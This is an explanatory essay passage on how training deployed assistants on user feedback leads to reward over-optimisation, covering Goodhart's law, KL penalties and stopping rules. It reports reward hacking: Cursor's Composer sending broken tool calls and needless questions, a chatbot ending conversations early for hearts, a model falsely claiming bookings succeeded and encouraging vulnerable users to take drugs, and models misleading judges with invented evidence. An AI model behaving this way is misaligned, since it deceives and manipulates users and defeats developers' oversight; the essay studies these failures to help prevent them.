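*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for a much broader task. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. Cursor records how users respond to Composer's work, converts the responses into rewards, and adjusts the model on billions of tokens (word fragments). It then tests the new version, including on CursorBench, a benchmark drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions, and releases it to users if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

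Cursor wants a short cycle so that the data come from the current model. The training algorithm works out which of the model's own actions led to higher rewards, and it can get this wrong if the actions come from an older version. Suppose users want more comments in their code, and each update makes Composer write more. Data from a version several updates old will still show too few comments after the current version writes the right number, so training will keep adding them. Jackson and colleagues warn that stale data make this kind of overshooting more likely. They add that the rewards are noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

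Part of the noise comes from having only one attempt at each task. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times in simulation. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the algorithm can compare them with the four failures. When the model's only attempt at a real user's task fails, the model may have done badly or the task may have been hard. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, calls live training "pretty inefficient". He says it also can't turn a poor model into a good one, because nobody would use the poor model and supply the feedback.

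Most of Composer's ability therefore comes from earlier training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. The base model scores 36.0 on CursorBench and Composer 2 scores 61.3.

The reported gains from the live loop are much smaller, though they measure different things. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals, sample sizes or starting rates. Chance is probably less of a concern than how to interpret the gains. If 80% of edits normally stay, then by the rule of thumb for A/B tests, about 7,700 independent edits per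 version would be enough to detect a relative gain of 2.28%, and Cursor has far more traffic than that. It is harder to tell whether Composer got better at programming, because Cursor hasn't published the reward formula and may have trained the model on some of the same numbers it reports.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer exploited two gaps in the reward. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests it sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer began to send broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't count against it. If success scores 1 point and failure scores −1, a real attempt at a task with a 70% chance of failure scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

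The other gap was that code Composer hadn't written couldn't lower its score, because part of the reward depended on the code it changed. Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave it no incentive to stop asking, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, but they don't say how.

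This habit could also raise the share of edits that users keep, one of Cursor's headline figures. Suppose that 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are risky. Users keep 90% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones, or 82 of 100 edits. If Composer asks a question instead of making each risky edit, they keep 72 of 80. The share rises from 82% to 90%, but users get ten fewer edits that they wanted. Nothing shows that this happened in the published A/B tests. Reporting the number of edits alongside the share kept would show whether it did, just as the number of suggestions helps readers interpret Tab's acceptance rate.

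### Whether users make hacks harder to hide

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and won't put up with cheating, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

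The case for training on real sessions has some merit. Cassano says that Composer can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to earn more reward, and using real sessions removes that problem. Programmers also have firmer grounds for complaint than people chatting for fun, because they can see that a command failed or that the program doesn't run.

But users can only object to what they notice. Composer typically gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security hole, or a design that makes the next change harder, may not show up for months, long after the model was rewarded for the edit. Users won't report the steering that Li describes either, because each easy answer is satisfactory on its own.

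Users also don't always penalise the hacks they see. Real users saw the goodbyes from Meta's aggressive version, and its rate of heart reactions went up. The argument from definition doesn't help here, because the developer still needs to find out whether the reward captures what users want.

Cursor's examples are weak evidence for the claim too. The company found the needless questions through monitoring, and it mentions no user complaints about either hack. Simulated training also hides fewer problems than the comparison suggests. While training Composer 2 in simulation, Cursor noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal for everything, and sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. In both settings, people found the problem by monitoring behaviour that the reward didn't cover.

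Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, since users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen its training cycle again as a result.

### Training on what users keep

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at Tencent that trains a code-completion model on users' finished code instead of their reactions. When the editor requests a suggestion, the software records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, it treats whatever code now fills the gap as the right answer. A larger language model trims this code to a suitable length, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe examples. The completion model then learns to reproduce the remaining code.

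Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. It rose similarly among outside users, from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model probably hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's staff. The AI's share of all the code written grew much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so, as with Tab, the acceptance rate overstates how much more the tool contributed. Engineers also kept revising how they extracted, checked and mixed the data during those months, so the trend doesn't show what the loop would have achieved without their intervention.

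Experiments by Dong and colleagues suggest that models can game their metrics, which they call "un-gamifiable". When the training data contained too many examples where the right action was to suggest nothing, the model became less likely to suggest anything. It could also learn to offer trivial completions, such as a closing bracket, that programmers would readily accept. The team prevented both problems by limiting the number of such examples in the training data.

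Training a model on programmers' finished code has one advantage over training it on their approval, because the model isn't rewarded for pleasing a user who then rewrites its code. But programmers sometimes settle for a quick fix, and the team acknowledges that the finished code may be a compromise. If a programmer misses a bug in a suggestion and keeps it, the next round of training can also use the buggy code as an example to copy.

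### A slower loop with people in it

Another Meta team had annotators assess the model's answers instead of training it directly on user feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. In each cycle, annotators talked to the latest version or read earlier conversations. They ranked pairs of answers, rewrote bad ones, and flagged needless refusals and stock phrases. The team changed the questions it asked annotators as new faults appeared.

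The main reward came from the annotators' preferences. The team also built models to predict five user signals, including hearts and thumbs-downs, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. It kept only two, whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used them to select training examples. It considers using such signals directly in reinforcement learning an open problem. It also tracked superficial features, such as emojis and the phrase "I feel like", to check whether the model was learning to score higher by using them. A similar count would have detected the goodbyes in the heart experiment.

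Each version had to pass offline tests before a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on each side. Seven of the eight versions after the public launch increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users did. Over the project, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Optimising for the number of hearts might never have produced that improvement.

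Human review did not prevent over-optimisation. The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of user prompts, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the live test, use among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the version had overfitted to the user traffic the reward model was based on. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

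The slow loop made that failure easier to trace because the team could compare each version with the previous one. A seven-day test of Composer could span more than 30 updates, and nobody can read a meaningful sample of failures before each update, but Cursor gets fresher data and can correct a fault within hours. Its loop isn't fully automatic either. Engineers rewrote the reward after each hack had appeared in a deployed model, whereas Meta's annotators could catch some faults before a version reached the public.

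Annotators bring their own biases, which is why the heart experiment was an attempt to do without them. They also work towards whatever aim the company sets. The character team's aim was engagement, so its process would correct a character that repeated itself but not necessarily one that made lonely users dependent on it.

How much human review a feedback loop needs depends mainly on how soon users can recognise a mistake and how much it harms them. Users can dismiss a bad Tab suggestion in a moment, so Cursor can leave most decisions about suggestions to the algorithm. If Composer introduces a security hole, the user may keep the edit, and the reward will count it as a success. Someone has to look for that kind of failure before Cursor trains the next update on it.

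## How optimisation separates the metric from the aim

Meta and Cursor had both chosen sensible metrics, since people tend to give hearts to answers they enjoy and programmers mostly keep edits that work. Yet Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, and Cursor's agent learned to send broken commands. A proxy can match the aim well across the answers a model gives today and still fail once training selects for the answers that score highest. Fairly simple mathematics shows when this leads only to a disappointing result and when it makes the model worse.

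### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four kinds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use their scheme.

Regressional failure happens because the proxy matches the aim imperfectly, so choosing the highest score also selects for error that happens to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the aim over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Causal failure happens when a third factor causes both the proxy and the aim, so raising the proxy does not advance the aim. In adversarial failure, a person or system games the measure.

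| Kind | Example from a deployed assistant | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Meta's reward model forecast 18% and 33% more hearts; the live gains were 10% and 28% | Gains shrink on a fresh measurement but stay positive |
| Extremal | Meta's reward model strongly preferred version 12 of the character model, but active users used it less | An independent measure rises with the score at first, then falls |
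| Causal | Users who gave more hearts were likelier to return, perhaps because people who like chatbots do both | In a randomised test the proxy rises and the aim stays put, even after a small push |
| Adversarial | Cursor's agent sent invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and those tasks dropped out of its score | Failures collect where nobody counts them, and the share of cases measured falls |

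These examples fit the four kinds, but they do not prove that the diagnosis is right. For instance, the shortfall in hearts was within the margin of error, and Meta never reported whether the heart-trained models kept more users. Whether Cursor's agent counts as an adversary depends partly on the definition. Its behaviour changed which failures entered the score, but nothing suggests that it planned anything.

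The same habit can also be an example of different kinds of failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with the length of answers. The failure is extremal if longer answers really are better up to a point, but the reward model keeps giving higher scores for length beyond it. It is causal if informative answers just happen to be long, so that padding an answer never improves it. A developer could find out which explanation is right by lengthening answers by various amounts at random. If quality rises and then falls, the developer can keep some of the extra length, but if quality never rises, length should not count towards the score.

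### A score that disappoints

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a developer has 100 candidate answers. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measured score is

score = quality + error,

where the error is independent of quality and has the same distribution. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5.

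Quality and error have the same distribution here, so neither has a better claim to the winning score than the other, and each supplies half of it on average. The winner's expected quality is about 1.8. For normal distributions with other variances and means of zero, the rule is

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

A developer who took the score at face value would expect a quality of 3.5 and get 1.8. That is still better than a random choice, which would average 0, and even selecting with a perfect measure would average only 2.5. Searching more candidates still helps. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's score averages 5.4 and its quality 2.7. The estimate for 27 unequal Arena variants followed the same rule.

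*Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest kind to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy a score is can scale it down. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds "only a very weak Goodhart's law" when the error is normally distributed. If all errors were like this, developers would have to lower their forecasts but could keep optimising.

### KL divergence as a measure of how hard training has pushed

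Picking one answer out of 100 is a mild form of optimisation. To compare it with long training runs, researchers use KL divergence. If the original model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it with probability P(x), then

KL = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum covers all possible answers. Say that a model used to be blunt half the time and flattering half the time, and after training it flatters 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it becomes large when the trained model often gives answers that used to be very rare.

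In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This has a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.4 for ten answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of answers adds roughly 2.3.

Possible gains grow with the square root of KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method can raise average quality by more than

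σ × √(2 × KL).

For the best of 100 answers this limit is about 2.7, close to the 2.5 that a perfect measure achieves.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare training methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling to have a similar effect on the reward. They also point out that a model's answers can change a lot without getting better or worse, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

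### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors in a metric are rarely extreme. With heavy-tailed errors, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and searching harder for a high score can then produce a worse result than a light search.

Suppose that quality is still normally distributed, but the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. The largest error is typically about 12 among 100 answers and about 120 among 10,000, while the highest quality averages only 2.5 and 3.9. The top-scoring answer therefore wins because of its error, and its quality is close to that of an answer picked at random.

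| Candidates | Winner's expected quality, normal error | Winner's expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | about 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0.03 |

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that, among the top-scoring candidates, a higher score can go with lower quality. This happens when the metric's error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the distribution of quality has.

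*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that keeping KL divergence small does not always prevent this. In the example above, errors of 1,000 points or more occur once in a million answers. If training makes them occur once in 100 answers, the average reward rises by at least ten points, and the KL divergence is only about 0.08. Errors of a million points are rarer still, but if training makes them occur once in 100,000 answers, the reward rises just as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. The reward can grow without limit in this way while the model barely changes and its average quality stays the same.

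The same paper proves that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, average quality instead keeps rising as the developer loosens the KL penalty, provided that quality has no upper limit.

The kind of error that real reward models make therefore matters. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores that the larger one gave to 16,000 ordinary answers were roughly normally distributed. The team also searched for strings of text that would get extremely high scores. A model that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would reach a KL divergence of 13 but gain less than 0.03 points. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the proof for light-tailed errors also requires them to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that this probably fails in practice.

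They note that a reward with an upper limit rules out this kind of runaway. A thumbs-up counts only once, whereas minutes of use and money spent have no obvious ceiling, so a few obsessive users could dominate the total. A ceiling does not prevent other kinds of failure, such as Meta's farewells, which earned only one heart at a time.

### The measured curves

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how over-optimisation develops during training. Asking people to judge the model at every stage would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human preferences and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for checking. They then optimised a language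 model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

The small reward model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed too at first, then levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of KL divergence, the change in the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d).

Here *a* sets how quickly the model improves at first, and *b* sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

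Calculus gives the point where further optimisation starts to hurt. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1),

and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

With larger reward models, the peak came at a larger d. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every size of reward model, while b became smaller as the reward model grew. If a is 1 and a larger reward model lowers b from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from d = 2.7 (a KL divergence of about 7) to d = 4.5 (about 20), and the best gold score rises from 1.4 to 1.8. A modest improvement in the reward model therefore allows much more training before quality starts to fall.

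More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at about the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues use the four kinds to explain their curves. Regressional error explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. It can't explain why the gold score later falls, because if errors are normally distributed, a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which training leads the model towards answers unlike any that the reward model has learned to judge. They did not expect adversarial failure because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models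 were.

The experiment also leaves out errors in human ratings. The gold model is right by definition, so the curves show only the damage from predicting its judgements badly. People can misjudge the answers they rate, and a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would reproduce every mistake.

### Whether fresh feedback moves the peak

A live loop differs from this experiment because new reactions arrive all the time. Gao and colleagues worked out what retraining the reward model at regular intervals should achieve. If the developer covers the same total distance in k rounds, each with fresh feedback, their formula predicts an extra gain of

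b × d × ln k.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run that reaches d = 7.4 ends with no gain. Four rounds covering the same total distance would end with a gain of 5.1, nearly four times the best that a single run can achieve.

That result is too optimistic to take literally, because the calculation assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up. The team did not test either assumption. Even in theory, retraining does not reduce regressional error. It also cannot correct a taste that the old and new raters share, and new votes on Arena have the same limitation.

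### Later tests of the curves

The reinforcement learning formula also fits well for some training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's preferences between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested such methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. So a developer can't avoid the problem just by doing without a reward model.

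Aouad and colleagues revised the picture in September 2026 by asking how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( ln M, KL ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons. Training further helps only until KL divergence reaches about ln M. After that the data have no more to teach, and the model starts to exploit the reward model's errors. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Doubling the number of comparisons supports only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

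They tested the part about data on a larger version of the 2022 set-up. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line. The pattern also held when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

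The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than these figures suggest. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment does show that returns diminish steeply. In the theory's simplest form, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by about 40%. A company with millions of users can collect far more reactions than any team of paid raters, but on these results the extra data adds less room for safe optimisation than it seems to. No humans took part in this study either, and Aouad and colleagues name tests with human preferences as a next step.

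### A model that can act on the measurement

All the calculations so far assume that the reward model misjudges some answers by accident, and that training finds those answers. A deployed assistant can also create errors that raise its score, because it talks to the person who rates it and can affect what that person knows and feels.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users, who talked to the assistant and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team trained the assistant on these ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

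In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the tool and tended to react badly to errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Suppose that one booking in ten fails, that users who are told their booking succeeded approve 80% of the time, and that users who are told it failed approve 20% of the time. Lying about failures then raises the assistant's approval rate from 74% to 80%, though it books no more tickets.

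The team tried to stop this by using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk customers out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If a customer didn't book, the assistant had no failed booking to report, and this behaviour was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

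In another scenario, users described a temptation such as taking drugs. The simulated feedback rewarded sound advice for most users, but it rewarded encouragement to give in for a small group whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage its members while treating everyone else properly. It could also learn this from other clues, without being told that these users were gullible.

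An overall metric would show this as a small success, because raising approval among 2% of users from 50% to 90% would raise average approval by 0.8 points. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either, as the assistant trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harm, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect.

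The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided how its simulated users would react, so the results can't show how many real people would reward an assistant for encouraging them to take drugs. But they do show that training can teach an assistant to single out such people, if they exist and it can recognise them. This makes live feedback riskier than paid rating in one respect. When users describe their lives, a model can learn tricks that work on people like them, whereas it usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

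Similar hidden damage may have occurred in deployed models, though the cause is less certain. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had language models grade 49 chatbots on emotional support, using nine scales from 1 to 10. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, while the overall score fell by only 0.32. If the overall score is a plain average, that one scale accounts for most of its fall. Telling GPT-5 to listen and not solve the problem raised its score on that scale by 3.46 points, so the model had not lost the ability. But the grades agreed only weakly with human ratings, and the study does not show that OpenAI's training metrics caused the change.

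### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people as judges. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded the question-answering model using either a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes or one built from judgements on this task. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because they had seen that people checking code mostly try a few simple cases.

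After training, 35 people judged the answers with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct verdicts. The models had hardly become more accurate, but the judges approved of their work more often:

| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
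|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the judges' own tests. The judges spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they had not become careless.

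A re-analysis has considerably weakened the experiment's apparent finding that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut the passages short during training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained the answer. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

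Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't improve, but the older model or the lack of reasoning may account for part of the original hacking.

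This covers only one of the three set-ups, and nobody has repeated the part with human judges. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the prompts, which is less drastic, and Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was deliberate, because real judges often can't read everything either. The published paper doesn't mention this.

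The original finding still holds in a narrower form. People accepted more wrong answers after the training when the model had no honest way to score better and the reward couldn't detect errors. Developers can avoid the first condition by giving the model what it needs to do the work. The second is common in live products, since people often ask an assistant because they can't judge the answer themselves. Carroll, joint first author of the experiment with simulated users, advised on the re-analysis. The re-analysis accepts that training on users' reactions has caused models to mislead people in real products, but disputes how much the Wen experiment shows about training with paid raters.

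### A loop that changes its users

In all these experiments, the users stayed the same while the model learned. In a live loop, people use the model for months, which may change what they want. Researchers call this performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. House prices are a standard example, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that estimates on the property website Zillow directly affect sale prices.

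The theory describes this with a function D(θ), which takes a model's parameters, θ, and gives the distribution of data that arises once that model is deployed (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026). Each release changes the data, the developer trains on the changed data, and the next release changes them again. Ordinary machine learning, by contrast, assumes that the data would be the same whatever the model.

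A small example shows where this can lead. Suppose that users who have never had a flattering assistant give the highest ratings when two answers in ten contain a compliment. People get used to praise, so every compliment the assistant adds raises the number they prefer by half a compliment:

preferred compliments = 2 + 0.5 × compliments given.

The developer trains the assistant to give as many compliments as users prefer. It gives two, and users come to prefer three. It gives three, and they prefer 3.5. The process settles at four, where the number given matches the number preferred. By every rating the product now fits its users perfectly, but they want twice as many compliments as they did at the start. If each added compliment raised the preferred number by more than one, the assistant would give more and more until every answer contained praise.

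*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating this as a new name for Goodhart's law. In the compliments example, the ratings stay accurate while the users change. They measure what users like at that moment, and a reward model could predict them without error. *Performative Prediction* (2023) observes that a model can do well in such a setting either by learning what people are like or by steering them towards whatever it predicts best.

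Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that a loop is working well. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, however strongly the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. A tutoring assistant might predict that a student will give up, offer easier work, and bore the student into giving up. The prediction would be right, and the assistant's records would contain another example supporting it.

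Little is known about how strong these effects are in today's assistants. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy made people keener to come back, but their experiments covered only a single session, so they can't show whether tastes change over time. Changing tastes would also undermine the case for fresh feedback, because the formula for repeated retraining assumes that each round is like the one before.

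Developers could test whether an assistant changes its users' taste by showing the same pairs of answers to newcomers and to people who have used it for a year. If the long-term users prefer the flattering answer more often, the assistant may have changed their taste, or people who already liked flattery may have been more likely to stay. To tell which, developers would need ratings from the same people when they first joined.

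## Limiting how hard the metric is pushed

Over-optimisation begins only after a certain amount of training, so a developer can try to stop before that point or delay it. Each method either gives up part of the real improvement or needs extra models or ratings. Most tests of these methods used small models and, like Gao and colleagues in 2022, a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters.

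### A penalty on KL divergence

The KL penalty subtracts β × KL divergence from the average reward. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training with human feedback, calls it the main lever in practice. Under this penalty, the ideal trained model gives answer x with a probability proportional to

Q(x) × e^(r(x)/β),

where Q(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer and r(x) is the answer's reward. Suppose that a model is blunt half the time and flattering half the time, and that the reward model scores flattery one point higher. With β = 1, the trained model flatters 73% of the time. With β = 0.5 it flatters 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1 practically always.

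The formula takes no account of why an answer scores well, so if the extra point were for being right, the penalty would hold back right answers just as much. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection in *Helping or Herding?*, arguing that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors and that developers want the model to change where the change is a real improvement.

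In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2022 set-up with open models and made a quarter of the preference labels wrong, because human annotators disagree about that often. With a single reward model, over-optimisation disappeared only when the penalty weight β reached 0.2, which also made the final model significantly worse than it could have been.

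Even a strong KL penalty can fail to prevent a bad habit that requires only a small change in the model's output. Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" more often despite such a penalty. Raising the share of messages with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.017, compared with 0.64 for picking the best of four answers.

The penalty also averages over all users. Suppose 2% of users are easily led, and an assistant encourages 1% of them to take drugs. If training raises that share to 90%, the KL divergence is about 3.8 in their conversations but below 0.08 when averaged over all conversations.

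Some developers adjust β during training to keep KL divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues warn that this could backfire if the reward model makes a few enormous errors. A model that has reached the target can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its other answers slip. Their argument is informal, and the reward models they examined did not seem to make such errors.

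### Stopping early

A developer can also save copies of the model during training and keep the one from just before quality starts to fall. Identifying that copy requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, which keeps rising during over-optimisation, even on new prompts. Lambert contrasts this with overfitting, in which a model improves on its training examples but gets worse on new ones. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes collecting fresh human ratings throughout training as a simple but expensive way to measure quality.

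In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) found a stopping rule that needs no ratings during training, only a limit on how much the proxy and the aim can differ.

The argument treats every possible model as a point in space, set by how often the model takes each action in each situation. The points fill a region with flat walls, because a model can't take an action a negative number of times. The proxy rises steadily in one direction and the aim in another, and the angle between them, θ, measures how far apart they are. As long as θ is below 90°, moving in the proxy's direction also improves the aim. But when training reaches a wall, it has to slide along it, which may lead away from the aim.

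As a simplified example, suppose an answer has one unit of space, and each point of accuracy takes two units while each point of flattery takes one. The rating is the sum of the two scores, but the aim is accuracy alone. Both scores start at zero, and training raises them equally until the space runs out, when each is 1/3 and the rating is 2/3. Replacing the accuracy with flattery can then raise the rating to 1, but it leaves accuracy at zero.

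Along the wall, ratings rise more slowly for each unit of distance, and the rule uses this as its signal. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. The aim's direction may be up to θ further away, so the aim could start to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°. This is the same as saying that training should stop once

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × fastest possible gain.

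In the example θ is 45°, so training should stop when the rate drops below 71% of its maximum. Along the wall the rate is only 32% of its maximum, so the rule stops training at the corner, before any accuracy is lost. But the rule doesn't find the best possible answer, which would have used all its space for accuracy and scored half a point instead of a third.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 trials in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as training pushed harder on the proxy. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. It stops training as soon as the reward might fall for any aim within the angle θ, even if it would still rise for most of them. In the four-fifths of trials with no fall to prevent,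 stopping early could only reduce the reward.

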